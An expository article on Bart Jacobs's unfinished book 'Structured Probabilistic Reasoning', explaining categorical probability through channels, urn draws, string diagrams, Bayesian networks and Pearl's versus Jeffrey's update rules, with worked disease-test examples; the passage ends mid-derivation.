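# Bart Jacobs's book draft "Structured Probabilistic Reasoning" and its categorical approach to probability

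## The book draft, its readers and its basic notions

*Structured Probabilistic Reasoning* is Bart Jacobs's unfinished book about discrete probability, which deals with separate outcomes such as dice rolls, coloured balls and test results. Jacobs makes the draft freely available online. The book belongs to the field of categorical probability, which describes random processes using category theory, a general theory of maps and how they compose. Jacobs starts from the idea that a conditional probability is a map that takes an element to a probability distribution. Since maps compose, one can build a large probabilistic model out of small ones and calculate with the pieces.

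Jacobs is professor of computer security, privacy and identity at Radboud University in Nijmegen, according to the university's page *Prof. B.P.F. Jacobs (Bart)*. He also works in theoretical computer science. His earlier books include *Categorical Logic and Type Theory* (1999), on the category theory behind logical systems, and *Introduction to Coalgebra* (2016), on the mathematics of states and observations.

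Jacobs labels the book an "incomplete draft" on his web page *Publications of Bart Jacobs* and dates the current version to September 2025. The page also lists a paper from 2026, so he had not replaced that version by then. He described the draft as "close to completion" in a November 2025 seminar abstract, *Categorical Probability Theory* (2025), while his paper *A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* (2025) cites it as a book "in preparation". Readers were already sharing the link to the draft in 2022, in a thread on the Category Theory Zulip (2022), a discussion server for category theorists.

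Other researchers seem willing to use the draft even though it is unfinished. *Layered Monoidal Theories I* (2026) takes a definition of conditional probability from section 7.3 of a text by Jacobs, almost certainly this one, and formalizes a drawing convention that Jacobs had used informally there. It also refers to Exercise 7.3.7. The numbered definitions and exercises suggest a textbook meant for study as well as reference.

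Jacobs explained part of his motive in a talk of April 2025. In the slides, *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning* (2025), he quotes a 1989 passage by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to bring probability into artificial intelligence. Traditional logic is monotonic, which means that adding information never makes a true statement false, whereas new information can weaken a probabilistic belief. Jacobs's example is someone who thinks of scientists as civilised and then attends a conference dinner that ends in a fist fight. Pearl asked for ways to express this kind of revision symbolically, without particular numbers. Some 35 years later, Jacobs wrote that "Embarrassingly, there is still no probabilistic logic for symbolic reasoning."

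In the seminar abstract, Jacobs adds a more mathematical aim, promising new results that are easy to state in categorical terms and that "have not emerged in the traditional approach". This is a stronger claim than that category theory makes old results tidier, and the mathematics of drawing from urns is a good place to test it.

The best guide to the book's intended readers is a chapter that covers the same material more briefly, *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* (Jacobs and Zanasi, 2020). Fabio Zanasi, a computer scientist at University College London, wrote in the Zulip thread that the book is a "very expanded version" of the chapter's framework. The chapter assumes no knowledge of category theory and presents the approach as natural for "systematic programmers". The approach is modelled on the theory of programming languages, which interprets a program as transforming the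 state of a computer. A probabilistic program instead transforms a distribution over states, so Jacobs and Zanasi call a distribution a "state".

The draft found readers among mathematicians as well as programmers. On the Category Theory Zulip, the person who opened the thread was comfortable with category theory, had once learnt measure-theoretic probability and wanted a way into the field. One participant called the draft a "treasure trove". These few enthusiastic messages are weak evidence of how well it teaches.

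### The trouble with P(Y | X)

Textbooks write Pr(B | A) for the probability of an event B given an event A. Learning A changes the distribution but not the event B, so Pr(B | A) is the probability of B under the new distribution. Jacobs and Zanasi call this notation "unfortunate". Next to the plain Pr(B), it makes B | A look like a new event whose probability is taken under the original distribution.

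The notation Pr also omits the distribution that the probability depends on. In one of Jacobs and Zanasi's examples, a distribution gives the elements a, b and c the probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so the event {a, c} has probability 1/2. Under a second distribution, with 1/4 on b and 3/4 on c, the same event has probability 3/4. Omitting the distribution does no harm when it stays fixed, as it does in much of elementary statistics. But a probabilistic program changes the distribution at every step, so Jacobs and Zanasi always write it explicitly.

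When X and Y are variables rather than events, P(Y | X) stands for a family of distributions on Y, one for each value x of X. The elementary definition of P(y | x) as the quotient P(x, y) / P(x) requires a joint distribution of X and Y, and the quotient is undefined where P(x) is zero. Jacobs instead makes the family itself the basic notion, as a function from X to distributions on Y. A laboratory can then describe how its test behaves on ill and healthy people without specifying how common the illness is. The function also has definite input and output types, so one can see which conditional probabilities can be composed.

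None of this changes the calculated probabilities. Jacobs and Zanasi show that their version of conditioning gives the textbook value of Pr(B | A) whenever A and B are ordinary events. People who build Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables that influence one another) already store conditional probabilities as tables with inputs and outputs. Any gain must come from what the new notation lets one write down and prove.

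### Multisets, distributions and channels

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C compose to give an arrow g ∘ f from A to C, read as "g after f". Composition is associative, meaning that h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f, and every object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow unchanged when the two compose. Sets and functions form a category, but arrows need not be functions, so they can also have random outcomes.

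The data in Jacobs's approach come as multisets. A multiset is a collection in which an element may occur several times and order does not matter. An urn with three red balls and two blue ones is the multiset

3|R⟩ + 2|B⟩

The brackets come from quantum theory and have no mathematical content here; they just separate the elements from their counts. Formally, a multiset on a set X is a function φ from X to the natural numbers that is non-zero for only finitely many elements, and M(X) is the set of all multisets on X.

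A function f from X to Y turns multisets on X into multisets on Y. The rule, as Jacobs and Dario Stein give it in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023), is to add up the counts of all the elements that f sends to the same place:

M(f)(φ)(y) = the sum of φ(x) over all x with f(x) = y

If someone paints the green balls blue in an urn 3|R⟩ + 4|G⟩ + 5|B⟩, the result is 3|R⟩ + 9|B⟩.

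*Categorical Aspects of Parameter Learning* (2018) treats a distribution as a special kind of multiset, with probabilities in place of counts. A distribution ω on X gives each element of X a number between 0 and 1. Only finitely many of these numbers are non-zero, and they add up to one. D(X) is the set of all distributions on X. Dividing the counts in a non-empty multiset by their total produces a distribution, so the urn with three red and two blue balls becomes 3/5|R⟩ + 2/5|B⟩. An urn with six red and four blue balls gives the same distribution. The division loses the total number of balls, which affects the probabilities when balls are drawn without replacement.

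A channel from X to Y is a function c that assigns to every x in X a distribution c(x) on Y. The probability that c(x) gives to y is c(x)(y), which textbooks write as P(y | x). If X and Y are finite, a channel can be written as a matrix with a column for every x and a row for every y, where every column adds up to one. Distributions and ordinary functions are special cases of channels. A distribution on X amounts to a channel from a one-element set to X, and a function f becomes the channel that gives f(x) probability 1 for every x.

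There are two things to do with a channel at this stage. The first is to push a distribution through it. If ω is a distribution on X, then c ≫ ω is the distribution on Y with

(c ≫ ω)(y) = Σ_x ω(x) · c(x)(y)

This is the prediction for Y of someone who believes ω about X. The second is to compose the channel with another one. If d is a channel from Y to Z, then d ∘ c is the channel from X to Z with

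(d ∘ c)(x)(z) = Σ_y c(x)(y) · d(y)(z)

The sum runs over the middle variable y, so y does not appear in the result. This is matrix multiplication, so the grouping law holds. Pushing ω through the composite d ∘ c also gives the same result as pushing it through c and then through d.

This composition is possible because D and M are monads. Here, a monad is a construction on sets with two operations. One turns a plain element into a trivial case of the construction. For D, the element x becomes the distribution 1|x⟩. The other flattens a nested case into a simple one. Suppose someone picks at random either a fair coin or a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and tosses it. The choice of coin is a distribution over two distributions. Flattening takes the weighted average, which gives heads a probability of 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 9/10 = 7/10. For multisets, flattening means emptying several urns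 into one. A few laws ensure that the order of flattening doesn't matter.

To compose channels c and d, one applies c to get a distribution on Y, applies d to each possible y to get a distribution over distributions on Z, and flattens the result, which gives the formula above. Category theorists call a function from X to D(Y) a Kleisli map for the monad D, after the mathematician Heinrich Kleisli, and Jacobs's seminar abstract uses this term. The abstraction is useful because the same definition of composition also covers continuous quantities when one replaces D with a suitable monad for continuous probability, with integrals in place of the sums.

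### A disease test

Suppose that one person in a hundred has a certain disease. A test for it comes out positive for nine in ten of the people who are ill, and also for one in twenty of the people who are healthy. The first fact is a distribution ω and the other two make up a channel t, from states of health to test results:

ω = 1/100|ill⟩ + 99/100|healthy⟩

t(ill) = 9/10|positive⟩ + 1/10|negative⟩

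t(healthy) = 1/20|positive⟩ + 19/20|negative⟩

Pushing ω through t predicts the rate of positive results:

(t ≫ ω)(positive) = 1/100 · 9/10 + 99/100 · 1/20 = 117/2000

That is 5.85 per cent. The remaining 1883/2000 is the predicted rate of negatives. Expected numbers in a group of 2,000 people make the sum easier to see:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
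| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely the disease is now. Bayes' rule answers this. For a prior distribution ω, a channel c and an observed result y, the new probability of x is

ω(x) · c(x)(y) / (c ≫ ω)(y)

The numerator is the probability that x holds and y occurs. The denominator is the predicted probability of y. After a positive test, the probability of illness is 9/1000 divided by 117/2000, which is 2/13, or about 15 per cent. This matches the table, where 18 of the 117 people with a positive result are ill. After a negative test, the probability of illness falls to 2/1883, or roughly one in a thousand.

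The probability of illness after a positive test is only 2/13, even though the test detects nine cases in ten, because healthy people are so numerous that even a small rate of false alarms among them produces most of the positives. Many people expect a much higher figure. In his 2025 talk Jacobs used the same test with a disease that affects one person in ten. The predicted rate of positives is then 13.5 per cent, and Bayes' rule puts the probability of illness after a positive test at 2/3. Only ω differs between the two cases, while the channel t stays the same, which is a fair argument for writing the two separately.

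The answers for the two possible results form a channel from test results back to states of health. It sends "positive" to 2/13|ill⟩ + 11/13|healthy⟩ and "negative" to 2/1883|ill⟩ + 1881/1883|healthy⟩. Unlike t, this reversed channel depends on the prior, so a clinic that serves a different population needs a different channel. Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the doctor knows the result for certain. If the doctor is only 80 per cent sure of having seen a positive, there are two competing rules, Pearl's and Jeffrey's, which give different answers.

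The test can be composed with another channel. In an example from Jacobs and Zanasi, a disease affects 5 per cent of people with low blood pressure, 10 per cent of those with medium and 15 per cent of those with high blood pressure. These probabilities define a channel s from blood pressure to health. If t is the test for this disease, the composite t ∘ s is a channel from blood pressure to test results, and it can be computed without first setting up a joint distribution of all three variables. The probability of a positive test is 0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0925 for low blood pressure, 0.135 for medium and 0.1775 for high.

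Composing s with t is convenient, but it assumes that blood pressure affects the test result only through the disease. If high blood pressure also interfered with the chemistry of the test, the composite would be wrong, and the modeller would need a channel that takes both health and blood pressure as inputs. The category doesn't determine which case holds, but the modeller has to choose between them because the two channels have different inputs.

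### From Lawvere to Markov categories

The idea of treating random processes as the arrows of a category is more than sixty years old. nLab, a category theory wiki, lists William Lawvere's work of 1962 and Nikolai Chentsov's of 1965 as the earliest constructions of such categories. In 1982, Michèle Giry introduced a monad for continuous probability, now called the Giry monad. Jacobs and Zanasi begin their account with Giry, and note that categorical methods are long established in functional programming but less so in probabilistic programming.

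A second line of work starts from axioms, instead of constructing probability from measure theory and then looking for categories in it. Its practitioners ask which properties of random processes a proof uses, take those as axioms, and then check that ordinary probability satisfies them. This led to the notion of a Markov category, an abstract setting in which one can run processes one after another or side by side, and can copy or discard data. nLab credits the foundations to Peter Golubtsov in 1999, Kenta Cho and Jacobs in 2019, and Tobias Fritz in 2020. The simplest example is the category whose objects are finite sets and whose arrows are channels, so everything in the disease test took place inside a Markov category. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses this category as its example of how probability fits into diagrams of boxes and wires.

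Jacobs has worked on both lines. His paper with Cho is about axioms and diagrams, including disintegration, which extracts a channel from a joint distribution. In many of his other papers, he calculates with particular multisets and distributions. A series of these, which nLab groups under urn models, is about drawing several balls at once.

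## Urn draws, string diagrams and Bayesian networks

### Drawing several balls at once

A handful of balls from an urn is a multiset, since the order of the balls doesn't matter. Drawing a handful is therefore a channel whose outputs are multisets. Textbooks have long had formulas for the probabilities of such draws but rarely treat the draws as composable maps, which Jacobs (2021) calls a pity in *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets*. He writes M[K](X) for the set of multisets on X with exactly K elements.

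Jacobs's name for dividing the counts in a multiset by their total is frequentist learning, because it amounts to learning probabilities by counting. For a non-empty multiset φ of size K,

Flrn(φ)(x) = φ(x) / K

Flrn sends each multiset on X to a distribution on X, so it is also a channel. It models drawing a single ball from an urn.

If the person drawing puts each ball back, the contents of the urn never change, and only the proportions matter. The input can then be a distribution ω. The multinomial channel mn[K] gives a draw φ of size K the probability

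mn[K](ω)(φ) = (K! / Π_x φ(x)!) · Π_x ω(x)^φ(x)

The fraction in front counts the orders in which the balls of φ could have appeared. Without replacement the number of balls matters as well, so the input has to be a multiset ψ of some size N. The hypergeometric channel hg[K] gives φ the probability

hg[K](ψ)(φ) = Π_x C(ψ(x), φ(x)) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For draws of two from an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, the channels give these probabilities:

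| Draw | With replacement | Without replacement | Share of red in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red | 9/25 | 3/10 | 1 |
| One red, one blue | 12/25 | 6/10 | 1/2 |
| Two blue | 4/25 | 1/10 | 0 |

Mixed draws are more common without replacement, since taking out a red ball makes blue more likely next time. The average share of red is the same, however. With replacement it is 9/25 + 12/25 · 1/2 = 3/5, and without replacement it is 3/10 + 6/10 · 1/2 = 3/5, which is the share in the urn. Jacobs proves this for every urn and every size of draw, as two equations between channels:

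Flrn ∘ mn[K] = id

Flrn ∘ hg[K] = Flrn

In the top equation, id is the channel that sends a distribution ω on X to ω itself. Statisticians already know both facts as the unbiasedness of the sample proportion. The channel version gives a short proof, at least for hg. Let DD be the channel that removes one ball at random. Jacobs shows that drawing K balls from N is the same as applying DD until K balls remain, so drawing two from five is the same as removing three. After one removal, the urn holds two red and two blue balls with probability 3/5, or three red and one blue with probability 2/5. The expected share of red is 3/5 · 1/2 + 2/5 · 3/4 = 3/5, as before. Since one removal doesn't change the expected share, repeated removals don't either.

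### The parallel multinomial law

Both channels draw every ball from the same urn. Suppose instead that a bag contains three biased coins, two of which land heads one time in three, while the other lands heads three times in four. The bag is a multiset of distributions, 2|ω⟩ + 1|ρ⟩, with

ω = 1/3|H⟩ + 2/3|T⟩ and ρ = 3/4|H⟩ + 1/4|T⟩

Tossing all three coins and counting the results gives a distribution over multisets. The probability of three heads is 1/3 · 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/12. The probability of two heads is the sum over the three coins that could land tails, 1/36 + 6/36 + 6/36 = 13/36. One head has probability 4/9, and no heads 1/9. The numbers come from Jacobs's own example, which labels the two sides a and b.

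He calls the general operation the parallel multinomial law. It turns a multiset of K distributions on X into a distribution over multisets of size K:

pml : M[K](D(X)) → D(M[K](X))

The law gets its name from one way of computing it, which is to make a multinomial draw for each kind of coin and add the results. The law also agrees with frequentist learning. In the example, the expected share of heads is 17/36, the average of 1/3, 1/3 and 3/4.

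Category theorists call such an operation a distributive law when it respects the monad structure on both sides. It makes "distributions over multisets" into a monad, so functions that return a random multiset can be composed just as channels can. No distributive law exists between ordinary sets and distributions, as the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin noticed about twenty years before Jacobs's paper. Programming theorists would like one because they usually use a set of possible results to model nondeterminism, where a program may go one of several ways with unknown probabilities.

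The obvious recipe fails for two fair coins, one with faces a and b and the other with faces c and d. Tossing both and collecting the results in a set gives {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, each with probability 1/4. Relabelling c as a and d as b then gives {a} with probability 1/4, {a, b} with 1/2 and {b} with 1/4. If the relabelling comes before the toss, the two coins become the same distribution, which a set holds only once, so there is a single toss and {a, b} never occurs. A distributive law has to give the same answer in either order. Multisets meet this requirement because they keep both coins, but for sets Plotkin's result rules out every recipe.

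Researchers had known for some time that a law for multisets exists, but nobody had written it out until Jacobs gave four equivalent definitions, with proofs that mix category theory and combinatorics. In *Multisets and Distributions* (2023), Kozen and Silva derive the law without combinatorics. They start with lists of distributions, sampling each distribution in turn and multiplying the probabilities. Then they apply the Parikh map, which turns a list into a multiset by forgetting the order. Every multiset comes from some list, so the equations that hold for lists carry over to multisets. Kozen and Silva acknowledge that their construction doesn't help calculate the probability of an event, because that requires the combinatorics they removed. It seems best to use their paper to understand why the law holds and Jacobs's for the formulas.

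### String diagrams

Most models also have channels that run side by side, and formulas for these soon become hard to read. Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, draw them instead. A box is a channel, with its input wires at the bottom and its output wires at the top. Each wire carries one type of data. Joining the output of f to the input of g gives g ∘ f, and placing f and g next to each other gives the parallel composite f ⊗ g, which runs them independently:

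(f ⊗ g)(x, z)(y, w) = f(x)(y) · g(z)(w)

A distribution is a box without inputs.

A coherence theorem, for which Cho and Jacobs cite André Joyal and Ross Street, makes reasoning with pictures rigorous. Two channels are equal if sliding boxes and bending wires turns one diagram into the other without changing what connects to what. The converse holds only for equations that follow from the general rules of sequential and parallel composition. The urn equation Flrn ∘ hg[K] = Flrn, for instance, cannot be proved this way because it depends on the numbers inside the boxes.

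Two special boxes handle data. The copier Δ sends x to 1|x, x⟩, and the discarder ends a wire. Discarding one of two copies leaves a plain wire:

(id ⊗ discard) ∘ Δ = id

Discarding the output of a channel c has the same effect as discarding its input:

discard ∘ c = discard

The probabilities in each c(x) add up to one. Discarding one wire of a joint distribution gives the marginal distribution on the remaining wires.

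Copying the output of a channel c, written Δ ∘ c, generally differs from copying its input and running c on each copy, written (c ⊗ c) ∘ Δ. If someone tosses a fair coin and copies the result, the outcomes are HH and TT with probability 1/2 each, whereas tossing two fair coins gives four outcomes with probability 1/4 each. The two channels are equal exactly when c involves no randomness, so this equality can define "deterministic" without using probabilities.

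In a Markov category, the abstract setting for such diagrams, every arrow satisfies the discard equation. In *Multinomial and Hypergeometric Distributions in Markov Categories*, Jacobs (2021) tries to reconstruct urn draws at this level of generality. He defines multisets of size K as lists of length K up to reordering. He also assumes that such quotients exist and that there is a uniform distribution on every finite number of options. From these he recovers frequentist learning and both multinomial and hypergeometric draws. Jacobs calls this a first step and leaves open whether an axiomatic theory should begin with multisets or with distributions.

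### A Bayesian network as a diagram

Jacobs and Zanasi take their main example from a textbook by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman. A student's grade depends on the difficulty of the test and on the student's intelligence. The score on the SAT, an American admissions test, depends on intelligence alone, and the strength of a recommendation letter depends on the grade. The test is difficult with probability 0.4, and the student is highly intelligent with probability 0.3. These are two distributions, ω_D and ω_I. The other three tables are channels c_G, c_S and c_L, so an intelligent student gets a high SAT score with probability 0.8 and any other student with probability 0.05. As a string diagram, the network looks like this:

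```
 Letter          SAT
    |             |
  [c_L]           |
    |             |
  [c_G]         [c_S]
  |   |           |
  |   +-----o-----+
  |         |
[ω_D]     [ω_I]
```

The same diagram as an equation, for the joint distribution of letter and SAT score, is

σ = ((c_L ∘ c_G) ⊗ c_S) ∘ (id ⊗ Δ) ∘ (ω_D ⊗ ω_I)

In the usual drawing of a Bayesian network, two arrows leave the node for intelligence, one to the grade and one to the SAT score. The string diagram has one wire and an explicit copier, marked "o", which makes it clear that the grade and the score depend on the same intelligence value.

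To find the probabilities for the letter alone, one discards the SAT wire. The box c_S then disappears by the discard equation, and so does the copier, because one of its branches is now discarded. These steps simplify the network before any probabilities are calculated. What remains is c_L ∘ c_G applied to ω_D ⊗ ω_I, which gives a strong letter with probability 0.502.

Other questions require reasoning against the direction of the wires. If the student got the lowest grade, the probability of high intelligence falls from 0.3 to 0.079, and the probability of a difficult test rises from 0.4 to 0.629. If the same student also has a high SAT score, the two probabilities become 0.578 and 0.76. Test difficulty and intelligence were independent before the evidence but are dependent after it, so two separate boxes can no longer represent them. Answering such questions with diagrams requires a way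 to reverse channels.

### Disintegration and the inverted test

Let σ be a joint distribution on X and Y, with marginal σ_1 on X. A disintegration of σ is a channel c from X to Y for which these diagrams are equal:

```
 X   Y          X     Y
 |   |          |     |
 |   |          |    [c]
 |   |    =     |     |
 |   |          +--o--+
 |   |             |
[  σ  ]          [σ_1]
```

As an equation, this is σ = (id ⊗ c) ∘ Δ ∘ σ_1, or in numbers σ(x, y) = σ_1(x) · c(x)(y). Dividing by σ_1(x) gives the textbook quotient. Where σ_1(x) is zero, any choice of c(x) satisfies the equation, so a disintegration need not be unique. For continuous quantities, one may not exist, although Cho and Jacobs cite a standard theorem that guarantees one for a large class of well-behaved spaces, including the real line.

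The disease test, which comes from Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, can now run backwards. One copies the state of health, sends one copy through the test t, and gets a joint distribution of health and test result. Disintegrating it in the other direction gives the reversed channel t† from results to health, with its probabilities of illness of 2/13 after a positive test and 2/1883 after a negative one. Bayes' rule gave these answers one at a time, whereas here they come from a single equation, which says that both directions lead to the same joint distribution:

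(id ⊗ t) ∘ Δ ∘ ω = (t† ⊗ id) ∘ Δ ∘ (t ≫ ω)

For a healthy person with a positive result, the left side is 99/100 · 1/20 = 99/2000, and the right side is 117/2000 · 11/13 = 99/2000. Discarding the test result on both sides gives t† ≫ (t ≫ ω) = ω. So if a clinic tests everyone and averages the updated probabilities of illness, it gets back the 1 per cent it started with.

Cho and Jacobs use disintegration and inversion to build a small classifier from a table of the weather on 14 days and whether people played outside. Disintegration extracts a channel from playing to each weather feature. For example, two of the nine days on which people played were sunny, so the channel gives sunny weather a probability of 2/9 when people play. Running the four channels in parallel on copies of the same input assumes that the features are independent given whether people played. Inverting the combined channel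 gives a probability of 0.205 that people play on a sunny, cool, humid and windy day, which matches the textbook answer.

### Why normalisation composes badly

Conditioning first removes the cases that contradict the evidence. This leaves a subdistribution, whose probabilities add up to at most one. Normalisation, written nrm, then rescales these probabilities by dividing each by their sum.

Normalising the parts of a model before putting them together can give the wrong answer, because the sum used to normalise depends on everything that came before. Suppose g keeps a patient only if the test is positive, so that g(ill) = 9/10|ill⟩ and g(healthy) = 1/20|healthy⟩. Applying g to ω gives 18/2000|ill⟩ + 99/2000|healthy⟩, and normalising this gives the correct 2/13 and 11/13. But normalising g first turns it into the identity channel, because 9/10|ill⟩ becomes 1|ill⟩ and 1/20|healthy⟩ becomes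 1|healthy⟩. Applying it to ω then just returns the prior, without taking the test result into account.

The 2021 version of Jacobs's book draft introduced a notation for this, according to Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*. To condition on an output wire, one bends it round so that it becomes an input, and shades the part of the diagram that needs normalising. The bent wire is a test for equality, which keeps only the cases where the wire carries the value supplied as evidence. At first the shaded boxes did not seem to fit with string diagrams, whose whole point is that one can take them apart. Over the next few years, several researchers found rules that do hold, among them Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull. One may pull a channel h out through the top of a box, and separate two boxes that sit side by side:

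nrm(h ∘ f) = h ∘ nrm(f)

nrm(f ⊗ g) = nrm(f) ⊗ nrm(g)

The map g above was not a channel, since its probabilities did not add up to one, so it had to stay inside.

These rules shrink a shaded box without ever getting rid of it. Jacobs and colleagues added the missing step. Suppose a box contains only a distribution ω followed by a copier, with one of the copies bent round into an input. On input x, the contents are ω(x)|x⟩, and dividing by ω(x) leaves 1|x⟩. The whole box is therefore just a wire:

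nrm(x ↦ ω(x)|x⟩) = id

This requires ω to have full support, meaning ω(x) > 0 for every x. If ω(x) = 0, there is nothing to rescale, and the box returns an empty subdistribution where the wire would return x. The rule also works with a channel c in place of ω if c(a)(x) > 0 for every input a and output x. This is a strong condition, which no deterministic channel meets when there is more than one possible output.

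### Conditioning in a fault tree

One example in the 2025 paper is a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers draw to work out how small faults combine into a large one. Each wire carries 1 for a fault or 0 for none. The gates are deterministic channels. An and-gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an or-gate outputs 1 if at least one is. One or-gate receives two basic faults, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, and the fault with probability 1/3 also feeds another part of the tree. The problem is to find the probability of a fault at the top, given the output of this or-gate.

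Jacobs and colleagues bend the or-gate's output wire into an input, shade the diagram and discard the wires they don't need. Then they pull the gates above out of the box. The or-gate itself remains inside, so they replace it with its inversion d, which goes from the gate's output back to the shared basic fault:

d(1) = 1/2|1⟩ + 1/2|0⟩

d(0) = 1|0⟩

The value 1/2 again comes from Bayes' rule. The or-gate outputs 1 with probability 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3, and in half of those cases the shared fault has occurred. Since d is a channel, it can move out of the box too. The box now contains only the predicted distribution of the or-gate's output, 2/3|1⟩ + 1/3|0⟩, with a copier and a bent wire. Both probabilities are positive, so the removal rule eliminates the box. The result is an ordinary composite of channels, which sends 1 to 1/8|1⟩ + 7/8|0⟩ and 0 to 1|0⟩. A fault at the or-gate therefore leads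 to a fault at the top with probability 1/8, and without a fault at the or-gate there is none at the top.

The gates are deterministic and so lack full support, but this caused no problem because the rule applied only to the distribution left in the box at the end.

Boxes can also be nested, as when Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two places and each tries to guess where the other will go. Each player conditions on choosing the same place as the other, whose choice already contains a normalisation. The rules merge the nested boxes into one, and after n rounds Bob's choice is the original distribution raised to the power 2n + 1 and normalised once. If the places start with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, one round raises the probability of the more popular place to 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 0.77.

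As a test, Jacobs and colleagues used part of "Child", a standard network that models the diagnosis of childhood diseases. They extracted a channel from two findings, the distribution of low oxygen in the body and the carbon dioxide level, to the oxygen level in the lower body. The channel covers all six combinations of findings, and its values matched the results of six separate queries in pgmpy, an existing software library. Comparing the six results shows that the carbon dioxide level makes almost no difference to the oxygen level.

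A hospital could compute such a channel in advance and look up the answers, though the authors offer this as speculation and report no timings. The table would grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no findings need 1,024 rows. A stored channel accepts either definite findings or a distribution over them, so a doctor who is unsure of a finding can still use it and get the answer that Jeffrey's rule gives.

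## Updating on uncertain evidence and learning from data

In his 2018 paper on changing one's mind, Jacobs considers a doctor who reads the test result in the dark and is only 80 per cent sure that it was positive. With the 1 per cent prior, Pearl's rule gives a probability of illness of about 3 per cent, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule gives about 12 per cent.

### Predicates and validity

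A predicate on a set X is a function that gives each element of X a number between 0 and 1. An event is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1. Unlike the probabilities in a distribution, the values of a predicate need not add up to 1.

The validity of p under a distribution ω is its expected value:

ω ⊨ p = Σ_x ω(x) · p(x)

If the validity is not zero, one can update ω with p by multiplying the two and rescaling:

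(ω|p)(x) = ω(x) · p(x) / (ω ⊨ p)

In his 2025 talk, Jacobs illustrated this with a fair die and a predicate "evenish", which has the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 on the numbers one to six. Its validity is 1/2. Updating raises the probability of a two from 1/6 to (1/6 · 0.9) / (1/2) = 3/10 and lowers the probability of a three to 1/30. Only the ratios between the values matter, so halving them all would give the same result, and a constant predicate changes nothing.

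Evidence often concerns the output of a channel when the question is about its input. If c is a channel from X to Y and q is a predicate on Y, one can pull q back to a predicate on X:

(c ≪ q)(x) = Σ_y c(x)(y) · q(y)

This is the value of q that one expects if the input is x. Distributions move forwards along a channel and predicates move backwards, and the validity is the same at either end:

(c ≫ ω) ⊨ q = ω ⊨ (c ≪ q)

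### Two answers for one patient

Pearl's rule turns the doctor's uncertainty into a predicate q, with q(positive) = 0.8 and q(negative) = 0.2. Pulling it back along the test t gives

(t ≪ q)(ill) = 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74

(t ≪ q)(healthy) = 0.05 · 0.8 + 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.23

The validity is 0.01 · 0.74 + 0.99 · 0.23 = 0.2351, so the updated probability of illness is 0.0074 / 0.2351, or about 3.1 per cent. Pearl originally described the method as adding a yes-or-no node to a Bayesian network. Jacobs points out that the table for such a node has one free number per input and is therefore a predicate.

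Jeffrey's rule turns the same uncertainty into a distribution, τ = 0.8|positive⟩ + 0.2|negative⟩, and pushes it through the inverted test t†. This averages the probabilities of illness after a definite positive and a definite negative:

0.8 · 2/13 + 0.2 · 2/1883 ≈ 0.123

The answers differ because "80 per cent sure" means something different in each calculation. In Pearl's rule, it describes the strength of the glimpse alone, which favours a positive result by four to one. The predicted rate of positive results is only 5.85 per cent, so even after the glimpse the probability that the test was positive is 0.0585 · 0.8 / 0.2351, or about 20 per cent. In Jeffrey's rule, 80 per cent is the doctor's final opinion about the result. To move from 5.85 to 80 per cent, the doctor would need evidence that favours a positive result by about 64 to one.

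Either rule can give the other's answer if its input is changed. In this example, Jeffrey's rule gives Pearl's answer with 20 per cent in place of 80, and Pearl's rule gives Jeffrey's with a ratio of 64 to one. The two rules agree when the result is certain. They also agree when all results were equally likely under the model, because the doctor's final opinion then depends only on the glimpse.

If a doctor is "50 per cent sure" that a test is positive, Pearl's rule leaves the probability of illness at 1 per cent. Jeffrey's rule raises it to 7.7 per cent, because 50 per cent is far above the predicted rate of positives. Jeffrey's rule leaves the prior unchanged only when the observed distribution equals the predicted one.

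Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules can differ by much more than they do in the disease test. Jacobs takes an example from a textbook by David Barber, in which someone is 70 per cent sure of having heard a burglar alarm. Barber follows Jeffrey's rule and gets a 69 per cent probability of burglary, while Pearl's rule gives 2 per cent.

### What each rule improves

Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proves that each rule improves a different quantity. Pearl's rule never lowers the validity of the evidence, because the change equals the variance of the pulled-back predicate divided by its validity, and a variance is never negative. In the disease test, the update raises the validity of q from 0.2351 to 0.0315 · 0.74 + 0.9685 · 0.23, or about 0.246.

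Jeffrey's rule never increases the divergence between the observed distribution and the predicted one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of τ from ρ is

D(τ, ρ) = Σ_y τ(y) · ln(τ(y) / ρ(y))

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance, since swapping τ and ρ generally changes its value. Before the update, the test had a predicted positive rate of 0.0585, so the divergence was

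0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.0585) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.9415) ≈ 1.78

When the probability of illness is 0.123, the predicted positive rate for a new test of the same patient is 0.155, and the divergence falls to 1.03.

Jacobs's proof for Jeffrey's rule relies on heavy results about matrices, and in 2021 he left open whether an easier one exists. He and Stein still called the proof "remarkably hard" in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*. In fact, a standard inequality about logarithms is enough. Let σ be the prior, σ′ the Jeffrey update and d the inverted channel. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

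ln((c ≫ σ′)(y) / (c ≫ σ)(y)) = ln Σ_x d(y)(x) · σ′(x)/σ(x) ≥ Σ_x d(y)(x) · ln(σ′(x)/σ(x))

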